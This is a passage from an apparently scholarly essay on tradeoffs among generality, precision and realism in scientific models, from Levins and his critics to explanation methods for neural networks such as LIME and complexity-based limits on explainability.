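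Levins's reply of 1993 gives good support to this reading. He writes that extra variables can reduce realism, though "not logically and necessarily but historically and practically". His reasons for expecting them to reduce precision are practical too. Modellers usually begin with the variables they know best, so the ones they add later tend to be harder to measure, such as emotional states in physiology or the behaviour of medical bureaucracies in an epidemic. Larger models are also often more sensitive to small errors in their coefficients. According to Levins, the very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not been conspicuously more precise than simpler ones.

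His remark about constrained maxima suggests a mathematical claim instead, but he never says what the constraint is, unless he means the modeller's limits. On the pragmatic reading, those limits are the constraint, and this is probably the best account of what he meant. This reading also makes the tradeoff contingent, though better notation would weaken it only by helping someone understand. For example, a mathematician can write a layer of a billion weights as the single letter *W*, but that doesn't help anyone understand the layer.

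Orzack (2005), in *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?"*, still maintained that Levins's claim is logically incoherent, classifies models arbitrarily and gives modellers no useful guidance. The charge of incoherence seems too strong, because the claim is coherent once one distinguishes increasing generality, realism and precision from maximising them. The complaint about classification is fair if the three strategies are meant to sort all models, but Levins said in 1993 that they were only directions in which people had been working.

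The complaint about guidance is harder to answer. A modeller should look for a change that improves everything if her model lies well inside the boundary, but she has to decide what to sacrifice if it is on the boundary. Levins gives her no way to find out which situation she is in. A researcher explaining a neural network has the same problem. If she has tried for a month to make her explanation both shorter and more faithful, and failed, she may have reached the boundary, or she may need a better idea.

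Orzack and Sober also worried that, on Levins's view, biologists could excuse any conflict between two models by saying that the models have different aims and should be judged by different standards. In a passage that Plutynski quotes, they call this pluralism a temptation "to be resisted" and recommend that biologists separate models by their assumptions and their fit to the data. Plutynski agrees that Levins would be wrong if he had made the choice of model a matter of taste, but she denies that he did. On her account, models do not fall into distinct types, and scientists use different models at different stages of answering different questions. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, who also defended Levins in 2006, thought the original paper was mainly meant to justify using many idealised models. Later work by Weisberg and others separated the possible tradeoffs into formal kinds.

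Orzack and Sober's warning still applies to anyone who collects partial explanations. If one explanation attributes a network's refusals to the mention of weapons and another attributes them to a hostile tone, their authors' different aims do not justify keeping both, since a test could decide between them.

### Whether agreement among false models is evidence

Levins had proposed that biologists should trust a result more when several models with different false assumptions lead to it. Orzack and Sober analysed the logic of this proposal. If one of the models is true, and all of them imply a result *R*, then *R* is true, even if nobody knows which model is true. But the models' agreement does not prove *R* if they are all false, or if nobody knows whether any of them is true. Levins called his models lies, so the argument appears to fail in his case. Orzack and Sober were also concerned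 that he was offering a way to the truth that did not depend on observation.

Levins answered that models are rarely entirely false. He divided each model into a core *C*, which all the models share and which may be true, and a variable part *V*, which the modeller adds for convenience. Suppose *C* and *V*₁ together imply a result *R*, *C* and *V*₂ together imply *R*, and so on. Then *C* implies *R* whenever at least one of the variable parts holds. If the variable parts cover every possibility, *C* implies *R* by itself. If they cover only a wide range of possibilities, a biologist can be more confident that *C* usually implies *R*. Levins admitted that this last conclusion is dull as a theorem but said it may be good biology.

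If *C* is true and the variable parts cover every possibility, then one of the complete models must be true, and Orzack and Sober accept the argument in this case. The two sides disagree only about the usual case, where a biologist has tried a few variations and hopes they are representative. Levins does not say how to measure whether a set of variations is wide enough, so his argument gives no way to determine how confident the biologist should be.

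Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, responds to Orzack and Sober's criticisms with a new account of the practice. He treats a robust theorem as a conditional statement that if a certain causal structure is present, then, other things being equal, a certain result will follow. One of his examples is Volterra's result that fishing both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators.

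A calculation with invented numbers shows what a modeller can learn by varying the assumptions. In Volterra's equations with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.01, *c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.005, there are 100 prey and 100 predators without fishing. If fishing removes both at an extra rate of 0.2, there are 140 prey and 80 predators. Adding a term for crowding among the prey, which Volterra left out, does not change the direction of either effect, so the result now looks robust.

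Next suppose that the predators, rather than the prey, crowd one another, which adds a term −*gy*² to the predators' equation, with *g* = 0.02. Without fishing there are now 500 prey and 100 predators, and with fishing there are 460 prey and 80 predators. Fishing now reduces the number of prey, but it still raises the number of prey per predator, from 5 to 5.75, as it always does in this model. So the claim that fishing increases the number of prey fails once predators crowd one another, while the weaker claim that it increases the ratio survives. The stronger claim would have held in any number of models without crowded predators, and that agreement would have been misleading.

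These calculations used no observations of fish. They show what would follow if the sea had a certain structure, and only observation can show whether it does. Levins is therefore right that agreement can support the conditional statement that *C* leads to *R*, and Orzack and Sober are right that it can't by itself support *R*. Levins in effect concedes the latter point, since he says that biologists use observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

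Plutynski goes a little further and calls robustness analysis something "near enough" to confirmation. She accepts that scientists would not stake their careers on a robust theorem, but thinks that it gains indirect or partial support if they can show that the false assumptions do no harm. She also argues that a false model can help to produce evidence, and gives an example from the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In a population of *N* individuals with two copies of each gene, new mutations appear at a rate of 2*Nu* per generation, where *u* is the mutation rate. If a mutation has no effect on survival or reproduction, its chance of eventually spreading to the whole population is 1/(2*N*). The rate at which such mutations take over is therefore

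2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*,

whatever the size of the population.

Almost no gene meets the assumptions exactly, since they require perfect neutrality and complete independence between sites. But a biologist can still use neutrality as a baseline, because departures from it can be evidence of selection. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared a gene in closely related species of fruit fly. They counted the mutations that alter the protein and those that do not, both among the differences between species and among the variants within each species. If all the mutations were neutral, the ratio of the two kinds should be the same between species as within them. They found more protein-altering differences between species than neutrality predicts, and concluded that natural selection had favoured some of them.

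According to Plutynski, Sober responded that such uses belong to the discovery of hypotheses, while his criticism concerned their justification. She replies that the same derivation often serves both purposes. She is right about the fruit fly case, but the justification there came from counting mutations, not from several false models agreeing. The example therefore supports the use of idealised models better than it supports robustness.

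By 2019 Orzack thought biology was moving away from robust theorems. Orzack and McLoone observe that biologists with plenty of data increasingly look for a model that fits one system closely and makes predictions other models do not share. They cite a model of immune cell signalling with hundreds of reaction steps, based on experiments on the pathway itself. Researchers who study neural networks have even better access to their subject. When several explanations of a network imply the same claim, they can overwrite the relevant activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Agreement among explanations can help them decide which claims to test first, but it is not a good reason to leave a claim untested.

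## Kinds of tradeoff and the case for many models, 2004 to 2025

Levins and his critics had partly been arguing about different things, because "tradeoff" can mean several relations between two aims. Weisberg argued from 2004 that the aims conflict because of the logic of representation. In *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (Matthewson and Weisberg, 2009), he and the philosopher John Matthewson distinguished the possible relations and argued that two of them hold between precision and generality.

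### Four relations between two aims

For any set of models, *P*(*m*) is how precise a model *m* is and *G*(*m*) is how general it is. The same definitions work for any other pair of aims.

| Relation | In words | In symbols, for any models *m* and *n* in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attenuation | Raising one aim makes the other harder to achieve | The effort needed to reach a given *G* grows with *P* |
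| Strict tradeoff | Raising either aim always lowers the other | If *P*(*n*) > *P*(*m*), then *G*(*n*) < *G*(*m*), and if *G*(*n*) > *G*(*m*), then *P*(*n*) < *P*(*m*) |
| Increase tradeoff | Nobody can raise both aims together | Never both *P*(*n*) > *P*(*m*) and *G*(*n*) > *G*(*m*) |
| Levins tradeoff | No model is best on both aims | No *m* has both the highest *P* and the highest *G* |

A strict tradeoff entails an increase tradeoff, since two aims that always move in opposite directions never rise together. It also entails a Levins tradeoff, provided the models differ at all. Suppose one model were both the most precise and the most general, and another were less precise. Under a strict tradeoff, the second model would be more general than the first, which contradicts the assumption that the first is the most general.

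An increase tradeoff does not entail a Levins tradeoff. If there are only two models, equally general but one more precise, then moving between them never increases both precision and generality, yet the more precise model has the maximum of both. A Levins tradeoff does not entail an increase tradeoff either. If three models score (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1) for precision and generality, then moving from the first to the second increases both, but no model scores (3, 2), the maximum on both. Simple attenuation entails none of the other three, because it concerns effort, and a modeller with enough time or money might still maximise both aims.

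Orzack and Sober's growth equation rules out an increase tradeoff between generality and realism, and therefore a strict one, but not a Levins tradeoff, the relation in Levins's diagram of possible models. A researcher with a poor explanation of a network may still be able to improve it on every aim under a Levins tradeoff, but under an increase tradeoff she can improve it on only one of the two conflicting aims at a time.

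### Why precision costs generality

Matthewson and Weisberg distinguish a model from the description that picks it out. The equation *dN*/*dt* = *rN* with *r* = 1.5 ± 0.1 describes a set of models, one for each value of *r* between 1.4 and 1.6. They define precision as how finely the description specifies its parameters. A convenient measure is 1 divided by the width of the interval, which gives *r* = 1.5 ± 0.1 a precision of 5 (1/0.2) and *r* = 1.50 ± 0.01 a precision of 50 (1/0.02).

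Generality is the number of targets that the set of models applies to. Actual generality counts only systems that exist, while possible generality counts every logically possible system, including populations of species that have yet to evolve. Possible generality is useful to biologists, who may ask how organisms with three sexes would reproduce in order to learn why real ones don't have three.

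Narrowing the interval around 1.5 from ±0.1 to ±0.01 cannot increase the number of actual populations that fit, because every population that fits the narrow interval also fits the wide one. The number can only stay the same or fall, which makes this an increase tradeoff.

The result is stronger for possible targets. Narrowing the interval removes some values of *r*, such as 1.42. A population that grows at 1.42 is logically possible whether or not one exists, and only the wide description fits it. Every narrowing therefore excludes some possible populations and every widening adds some, so the tradeoff is strict.

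Suppose that three real populations have *r* = 1.42, 1.50 and 1.58. All three fit *r* = 1.5 ± 0.1, but only one fits *r* = 1.50 ± 0.01, so making the description ten times more precise reduces its actual generality from three populations to one. If all three had *r* = 1.50, the narrower description would be more precise and have the same actual generality. As a matter of logic, narrowing the range can't increase generality, but how much generality falls depends on heterogeneity, meaning how much the systems differ in the respects that matter.

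The narrow description can lose a little scope or a lot. Suppose that growth rates follow a bell curve centred on 1.5. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the wide description fits about 95 per cent of populations and the narrow one about 16 per cent. If it is 0.005, the wide description fits practically all of them and the narrow one still fits about 95 per cent. For an explanation of a neural network, the loss depends on how differently the network treats the inputs that the explanation is meant to cover, and no theorem about models can establish how large those differences are.

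Another limit of the argument is that it applies only when one description's interval lies inside the other's. The description *r* = 1.50 ± 0.01 is more precise than *r* = 3.0 ± 0.1, and if most real populations grow at about 1.5, it is also more general. A modeller who started with the wrong central value can therefore gain both precision and generality by correcting it. The researcher with the one-line rule about weapons was in that position when her colleague thought of a better rule.

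Counting possible targets also raises a technical problem. There are infinitely many numbers between 1.4 and 1.6, and exactly as many between 1.49 and 1.51, since stretching the shorter interval tenfold pairs each number in it with one in the longer interval. Counting would therefore make the narrow description as general as the wide one. In *The generality of scientific models*, Lewis and Belanger (2015) argue that the number of cases is an inadequate measure of generality, and propose measure theory, the branch of mathematics that generalises length and volume. If possible generality is the length of the interval, it equals 1 divided by the precision, and the strict tradeoff follows.

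But lengths depend on the scale. The interval from *r* = 0.1 to 0.2 is as long as the interval from 1.0 to 1.1. If a biologist describes the same populations by how long they take to double, which is 0.693/*r*, the first interval becomes 3.47 units long and the second only 0.063. So someone has to choose a scale before comparing how general the two descriptions are. When one interval contains the other, however, the wider one is more general on either scale, so the original argument still holds.

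### What lowers the price

Whether a model applies to a target depends on how close a match the modeller requires. Matthewson and Weisberg call these requirements fidelity criteria. In the example so far, a population counted only if its growth rate lay inside the interval. If the modeller also accepts any population within 0.1 of the interval, the narrow description covers rates from 1.39 to 1.61. That range includes all three populations, so the extra precision no longer excludes any of them. The loss of possible populations also shrinks. The wide description now covers a range of 0.40 and the narrow one a range of 0.22, so the narrow range is more than half the width of the wide one, up from a tenth.

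The looser standard covers more populations, but its predictions for some of them are worse. If a modeller uses *r* = 1.50 for the population that really grows at 1.58 per year, then after five years the population will be about 50% larger than predicted. Likewise, a claim that an explanation holds for all inputs means little until someone states how large an error is allowed.

She could instead model fewer aspects of each population. Suppose she also claims that the environment can support 1,000 ± 50 individuals, but the true figures for the three populations are 980, 1,400 and 1,010. Her description doesn't fit the second population, even with the wide interval for *r*. If she drops this claim, it fits again. She has gained generality and kept the precision of *r*, but she can no longer predict where growth will stop.

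Matthewson and Weisberg use "scope" to mean the aspects of a system that a modeller intends to represent. The scope of an explanation of a network is closer to what they call generality. Narrowing scope in their sense can increase generality. For example, an explanation that predicts only whether a model will refuse a prompt may hold for many more prompts than one that also predicts the wording of the refusal.

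### Causal detail and the systems studied

In his dissertation, *Generality and the limits of model-based science*, Matthewson adds a second in-principle tradeoff, between generality and causal detail. He argues that under a specific kind of multiple realisability, in which different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, any increase in the causal detail a model represents lowers its generality. For example, "she gets 400" is true of both pupils who multiplied 25 by 16, but adding "by long multiplication" makes it true of only one.

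Yoshida (2020), in *Multiple-Models Juxtaposition and Trade-offs among Modeling Desiderata*, gives a biological example of a tradeoff between detail and scope. A drawing of a cell with only a membrane and a nucleus applies to most cells of animals and plants. A drawing that also includes an axon and dendrites, the long fibres of a nerve cell, applies only to neurons. Yoshida also separates detail from realism. A model lacks detail if it leaves relevant things out, and it lacks realism if it contains false assumptions, so the simpler drawing can lack detail and still be wholly realistic.

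For explanations of networks, this means that mechanistic detail limits scope if the network reaches similar outputs by different internal routes on different inputs. If it uses one route throughout, a researcher can describe that route in full and still cover every input. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish the two cases, so she may not know how much the extra detail has reduced her explanation's scope until she looks inside the network on many inputs.

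But more detail does not always narrow a model's scope. Holling had distinguished strategic models, which are as simple as possible to reveal general patterns, from more complex tactical models, which predict particular systems. In *Do simple models lead to generality in ecology?* (2013), Evans, Grimm and colleagues reject the maxim that "simple means general means good" and argue that complex models can be general too. The paper's thirteen authors included both Orzack and Weisberg, who had disagreed over Levins.

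The conflict with Matthewson is only apparent, because an added part can either narrow or widen a model's scope. Requiring an axon excludes cells that lack one. Orzack and Sober's crowding term is optional, so adding it lets the model cover more populations. The refusal rule with forty exceptions is like the crowding term, since its author made it longer to cover more cases. Simplicity and scope can therefore conflict where precision and scope do not.

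Matthewson (2011), in *Trade-offs in Model-Building*, asks why the tradeoffs that Levins described had a noticeable effect on modelling in population biology but not in other fields. If they came only from the logic of models or the limits of scientists, they should affect physics too, since physicists use similar mathematics and have similar minds. Matthewson argues that philosophers had paid too little attention to the systems that each science studies. Population biologists study heterogeneous groups, while many physicists study identical particles. Physicists do face some of the same variety now that they can measure and model the peculiarities of a single sample of material, but Matthewson's explanation still seems right, at least for generality and precision.

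### Whether a tradeoff calls for many models

Levins concluded that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models. This conclusion does not follow from the tradeoff without another premise. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, observes that philosophers often conflate two responses to a tradeoff, which are building one model that sacrifices an aim and building several models that serve different aims. A fishery manager who only wants to predict next year's cod catch can use one precise, narrow model. Several models make sense for people who have aims that no single model can combine.

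Levins gave two arguments for his conclusion. The first is that understanding, predicting and modifying nature call for different strengths in a model. The second appeals to robustness, meaning agreement among models that make different false assumptions. The philosopher Michael Goldsby argued in 2013 that a tradeoff between generality and precision cannot support one of these arguments.

Robustness seems to be the weaker argument for many models here. The wide description *r* = 1.5 ± 0.1 must be true whenever the narrow one, *r* = 1.50 ± 0.01, is true, so their agreement on a result is no evidence for it. A robustness test needs models with different false assumptions, and the tradeoff between generality and precision gives a biologist no reason to make any false assumption. The argument from purposes is stronger, because a biologist may well want the wide description for comparing species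 and the narrow one for managing a particular population.

Even models with different assumptions may be less independent than they look. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) report that some critics therefore think agreement among models only appears to be evidence. They add that disagreement can be as valuable as agreement, or more so. If a result disappears when a modeller changes one assumption, she learns that the assumption matters without having to show that her models are independent.

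Veit defends a much stronger pluralism, on which scientists need multiple models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon. The tradeoff between generality and precision can't establish this, since a single model can be both the most general and the most precise when its targets are alike. Walmsley (2020) makes a narrower case about climate models. They need data that nobody can obtain, they strain the available computers, and their builders can't understand them. Levins made the same three complaints about brute-force modelling in 1966, and Walmsley applies Levins's remedy of using several complementary kinds of model, some of them much simpler. Walmsley's argument is more persuasive than Veit's because it rests on known difficulties with a particular kind of model.

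Building several models does not remove the tradeoff, which Rice says still limits each model. It also creates a new problem, which the three populations illustrate. A biologist could describe them separately as *r* = 1.42 ± 0.01, *r* = 1.50 ± 0.01 and *r* = 1.58 ± 0.01. Each description has a precision of 50, and together they cover all three populations. But if she meets one of these populations without knowing which it is, she can say only that *r* lies in one of three intervals. Their total width is 0.06, so her precision is about 17. To get back to 50, she needs a rule that correctly assigns each population to its description.

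A fourth population with *r* = 1.46 would fit none of the three narrow models, although it would fit the original wide description. A set of narrow models can thus cover every known case and still leave gaps. Anyone who combines narrow explanations of a network needs a rule for choosing among them and a way to detect inputs that none of them covers.

Yoshida describes a different use of many models, which he calls juxtaposition. Developmental biologists who study how branched organs form want both the details of each organ and the features that organs share, so in review articles they print detailed diagrams of two organs side by side. Readers can then compare the diagrams to see what the organs have in common, without losing the details of either. This differs from making several models of one phenomenon because each diagram is about a different organ.

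The similarities biologists find between branching organs depend on which pair they compare. Around 2000 they often compared the air tubes of flies with the lungs of mammals, and emphasised the molecules involved in both. Later reviews more often compared the air tubes with the blood vessels of vertebrates, and emphasised shared activities of cells and their overall organisation. Both comparisons may be sound, but a reader who saw only one would get a partial idea of what branching organs have in common. Yoshida also grants that a single model is sometimes enough. A textbook diagram of how one neuron signals to another can be as detailed as a beginner needs and still apply to many species.

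### Applying widely and applying well

Elliott-Graves (2022), in *What are General Models About?*, argues that wherever systems are complex and heterogeneous, there is a tradeoff between applying a model to many of them and fitting them well. To cover many systems, a modeller keeps the factors they share and leaves out those peculiar to each. If the omitted factors are real causes, the model will predict many of the systems badly. For example, Raymond Pearl and a colleague fitted the logistic equation to the human populations of several American states and to fruit flies in a laboratory. This early success led Pearl to claim that the equation described a general law of population growth, but ecologists have since found many exceptions.

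Elliott-Graves separates general models, which are about many actual systems, from generic ones, which explore how something could happen. Her main example of a generic model is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two kinds occupy a checkerboard grid and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even when the threshold is only 30 per cent, the two kinds soon separate into blocks. Schelling did not base the model on any city, and it is valuable because it shows that mild preferences could produce segregation.

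Weisberg had compared the output of such a model with a census map of Philadelphia. In both, about 75 per cent of neighbours were of the same race. Elliott-Graves replies that this resemblance does not show why Philadelphia is segregated, because historians and sociologists have documented another cause, deliberate government policy. In the terms used for explanations of networks, the match was behavioural and did not establish the mechanism. She also cites a study by Ryan Muldoon and colleagues (2012), in which the grid became segregated even when agents preferred neighbours *unlike* themselves. A result that holds in so many possible worlds may come from how the modeller built the grid, so high possible generality can be a warning sign.

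According to Elliott-Graves, some ecologists now recommend more modest generalisations, while others, sometimes in leading journals, accuse them of missing the bigger picture. She seems to favour the modest approach herself. In *Ecological Complexity* (2023), she argues that ecological systems are causally heterogeneous, meaning their behaviour varies across space or time, which makes both generalisation and prediction difficult. But she is optimistic, because she thinks ecologists already have tools for dealing with this heterogeneity, even if philosophers of science have historically distrusted those tools. The refusal rule restricted to English prompts is a modest generalisation of this kind.

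### Limits of experiment

Rice's own tradeoff is between models that scientists can test against available experiments and models that apply in many contexts. Ecologists want to explain what happens to many species over decades or centuries and across large regions. But the ecologist Stuart Pimm complained in 1991 that a ten-year study counted as long and that experiments rarely covered more than a few hectares. A model fitted to such data is limited to similarly short periods and small areas.

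Rice uses two examples from biology to show what each side of the tradeoff gives up. The biologist Kenneth Wilson ran eight laboratory experiments on a beetle that lays its eggs on seeds, measuring, for example, how larvae compete for food when several share a seed. He could then compare rival models of how many eggs a female should lay with his measurements, but these came from one population of one species. Fisher, by contrast, represented fitness by a single rate of increase that a biologist could define for any population. He admitted that nobody would ever have all the information needed to calculate the genetic changes in a real population, if only because there are often more genotypes to measure than organisms alive.

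In Rice's third case, both aims improve together. Physicists can describe a material by quantities at a scale between single atoms and the whole sample. Some of these quantities are stable enough to measure by scattering X-rays or neutrons off the material. They also depend little on details at smaller scales, so the same model applies to many materials. Rice concludes that the tradeoff is only simple attenuation, and that its strength depends on the systems, the instruments and the available mathematics.

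Researchers who study neural networks largely escape Fisher's difficulty, because they can record every activation. But they still face Wilson's, because they run their experiments on particular prompts and the results may not carry over to others. When they look for features, they are in effect hoping to find quantities like the physicists', which they can measure on any one input and which keep the same meaning across many.

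## Simple stand-ins for opaque models, 2016 to 2025

A researcher can explain a network without looking inside it. She feeds it inputs, records its outputs and fits a much simpler model that imitates the network. She then reads the simple model as an explanation of the network. Such stand-ins aim only at behavioural faithfulness, and they work for any model she can run.

### How LIME explains one prediction

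*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for building such stand-ins. LIME explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a model sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and a user wants to know why it put a particular post under atheism. LIME makes many copies of the post, each with random words deleted, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The user gets a short list of words, each with a weight for or against "atheism".

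In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*),

where *f* is the original model. *L* adds up the squared differences between *f* and *g* over the altered inputs, *π*ₓ is the weight that each altered input gets for its closeness to *x*, and *Ω* is the complexity of *g*. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set *Ω* to zero for explanations of up to *K* words and to infinity for longer ones.

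This formula includes all three aims. Like Søgaard's sum, it adds the explanation's discrepancy from the model to the explanation's size, but it has a separate symbol for scope, *π*ₓ. A person chooses *K* and decides how quickly *π*ₓ falls with distance. The program then finds the most faithful explanation it can within those limits, rather than balancing the three aims itself.

An explanation of only a few words can expose a bad model. The newsgroup model correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, yet the words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the message headers that would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

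Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that their stand-ins for image models, which use the presence or absence of patches of the picture, cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They also noted that if a model's output is highly nonlinear even close to *x*, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. The user can measure how poor the fit is on the altered inputs.

### Why no stand-in is best everywhere

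Suppose a model's output is *x*² and the stand-in has to be a straight line. Near *x* = 1 the best line is 2*x* − 1, so the output appears to rise with *x*. Near *x* = −1 the best line is −2*x* − 1, so the output appears to fall. Over the range from −3 to 3, the line with the least squared error is flat, as if *x* had no effect.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model to the opaque one in a neighbourhood around an input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error, which helps to explain why they often disagree about the same prediction.

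They also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. Then every explanation, however good near its own input, has an error of at least *d* in some other neighbourhood. This is because any simple model has an error of at least *d* at its worst input, by the definition of *d*, and some neighbourhood always includes that input. For *x*² between −3 and 3, the line with the smallest worst-case error is flat at 4.5 and is off by at most 4.5, so *d* = 4.5. The line 2*x* − 1 is almost exact near *x* = 1 but is off by 16 at *x* = −3.

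When simplicity is held fixed, faithfulness conflicts with scope, and *d* depends on the system. If the model is a straight line, *d* is zero and one explanation can work everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case to choose among methods, since a good method should exactly recover any model that belongs to the simple class. The theorem leaves open whether the bad neighbourhood matters in practice, because the proof picks one where the explanation does badly, and real inputs may never fall there. Han and colleagues still seem right to conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood.

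Even an exact local explanation can leave a model's behavior on other inputs undetermined. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for explanations that give the model's gradient at an input *x*, meaning how fast the output changes with each feature there. For any smooth function *g* that makes the same prediction as the model at *x*, one can build a function that equals the model in a tiny ball around *x*, equals *g* outside a slightly larger ball, and joins the two smoothly in between. This function has the model's exact gradient at *x*, but if the balls are small enough, it behaves like *g* on every other input in a given sample. Someone who knows only the gradient therefore can't rule out that the model behaves like *g* on those inputs, and needs a further reason to extend the explanation to them, such as a known limit on how sharply the model's output can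 curve.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build models that are interpretable from the start, partly because stand-ins lack perfect fidelity. If a stand-in matched the model on every input, it would in effect be the model, and nobody would need the original.

This is a good argument about stand-ins that cover every input. It does not apply to a LIME explanation of one loan decision, which could match the model perfectly on similar applications without being able to replace it. The argument is also only about outputs. A perfect stand-in would give the same answers as the model but might reach them differently, as the two pupils did when they multiplied 25 by 16.

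The argument also doesn't rule out perfect, simple stand-ins, and Rudin would have people use one where it exists. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The paper's expectation is that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Her proposal puts the burden of proof on anyone who relies on a tradeoff, whereas Levins put it on anyone who denied one.

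Some evidence supports her view. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, cites a study of a tool that several American states used to score offenders' risk of reoffending. The tool used 137 variables, but age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict its results. However, Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers consider deep networks more accurate in tasks such as image recognition and translation.

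### A proof about shortest programs

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a theorem close to Rudin's argument. Rao treats the model *f* and the explanation *g* as functions from inputs to outputs. The complexity of a function, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. By the complexity gap theorem, if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *f* and *g* differ on at least one input.

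To prove it, suppose *f* and *g* agree on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*. That makes *K*(*f*) no larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler. The proof doesn't need the constant.

The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that *K*(*f*) is large. A network with a trillion weights might compute a function that a page of code could also compute. As Rao acknowledges, no general procedure can calculate *K*, so nobody can tell just by examining a network how short an equivalent program could be. The shortest program must be known to be long before the theorem supports the objection that large models cannot be compressed into readable accounts.

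Rao also takes *K* to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand what a function does. A chess program that tries every continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move is a counterexample. It would fit on a few pages and play perfectly, though far too slowly to be of use. Any programmer could understand how it works, but nobody could predict its moves from reading it.

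Rao defines an explanation only in terms of its outputs, so a program that reproduces all of the network's outputs through different steps counts as perfect. The shortest such program, of length *K*(*f*), need not follow the network's actual steps, so an account of those steps may have to be longer. The theorem therefore gives at best a minimum length for a mechanistically faithful explanation.

It also guarantees a difference on only one input. Suppose a model looks at 20 yes-or-no features, which allows 1,048,576 inputs, and answers "no" to all but 1,000 of them, scattered at random. A program that always matches the model has to identify the exceptions, which typically takes about 11,000 bits. "The model always answers no" is far shorter and is right on 99.9 per cent of inputs. A large gap in complexity therefore need not mean a high error rate, although the errors may still be serious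 if those 1,000 exceptions are the cases a safety reviewer cares about.

Now suppose the 1,000 exceptions never come up in use. The short explanation then has no errors on the inputs that do. This is a counterexample to Rao's lemma that any explanation simpler than the model must have some average error, even if the average covers only part of the inputs. Rao's proof assumes that a program could correct the answers on the remaining inputs with little extra code, but here the corrections need a lot of code. A perfect explanation can therefore be short if its scope leaves out the irregularities.

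At the other extreme is a function whose answers are set by coin tosses, so the answer for one input gives no information about the answer for any other. Rao's method of proof shows that almost any explanation of such a function will be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs if it is up to about 18 per cent as long as the full table of answers. Anything a person could read would be far shorter than that. Rao states the result for all lengths short of the full table, which is too strong, because an explanation could store 60 per cent of the answers and guess the more common answer for the rest, and it would be wrong on at most 20 per cent of the inputs. A trained network is unlikely to be this hard to explain, because it could not predict new cases if its task had no regularities.

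### The cost of covering more inputs

Many models are smoother than a table of coin tosses. Suppose a model's output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, and an explanation must be accurate to within *δ*. One can then divide the input space into small boxes and list one output for each. With *d* features, the number of boxes grows roughly as (*L*/*δ*)^*d*. If each feature needs ten intervals, three features give 1,000 boxes and twenty give 10²⁰.

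These figures apply to one method and are not a minimum for every smooth model, since a model with a constant output needs only one number. Rao also shows that the method needs fewer boxes if real inputs fill only a small part of the space. Inputs with 1,000 features may lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, which reduces the exponent from 1,000 to ten. With ten steps per dimension, the method still needs ten billion boxes.

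Local explanations seem much simpler. By Rao's theorem, an explanation for all inputs within a distance *r* of a given one needs only about log(*Lr*/*δ*) bits. For example, if *L* = 2 and *δ* = 0.1, the output can't change by more than *δ* within a distance of 0.05, so a single number describes it well enough. But a reader learns from that number only that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical answers, not which features matter.

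The proof fails for larger neighbourhoods. Rao divides them into regions and counts the code that finds the right region, but leaves out the code needed to store each region's output. With ten features and a distance of 0.5, there would be roughly ten billion regions. So the theorem is no reason to think an explanation can be local, cover a wide neighbourhood and stay short. LIME's weighted sums may do better than single numbers, but only where the model is close to linear.

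### What a regulator can require

Rao also claims that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Rao argues that a model with unrestricted capabilities can be more complex than any explanation a person could follow. Every understandable explanation of such a model must then contain some error, which stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows.

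The last step does not follow. Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between a right output and a wrong one, and it stays the same however large the gap becomes. The bound amounts to one wrong answer on some input for a model that answers yes or no, and could be a change in the last decimal place for a model that outputs a probability. The link between capability and complexity is also doubtful, since a short program can play perfect chess.

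Regulators who permit every possible system still can't promise that each one will have a short and almost exact explanation of all its behaviour, because they also permit the table of coin tosses. No readable explanation of a large table would be nearly right. We can only find out whether a particular system has such an explanation by studying that system.

Rao sees three ways out: restrict how complex systems may be, tolerate a stated amount of error, or give up on explanations that people can follow. Narrowing the scope is a fourth, and Rao's own recommendations include it. Rao proposes that each requirement specify a purpose, the inputs relevant to that purpose and the error allowed. Rao also suggests that the European Union's AI Act may contain contradictory demands, because Article 13 requires "sufficient transparency" for users to interpret a system's output. This seems unfair to the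 Act, since users can interpret an output without an exact account of everything the system does.

### False explanations that are still useful

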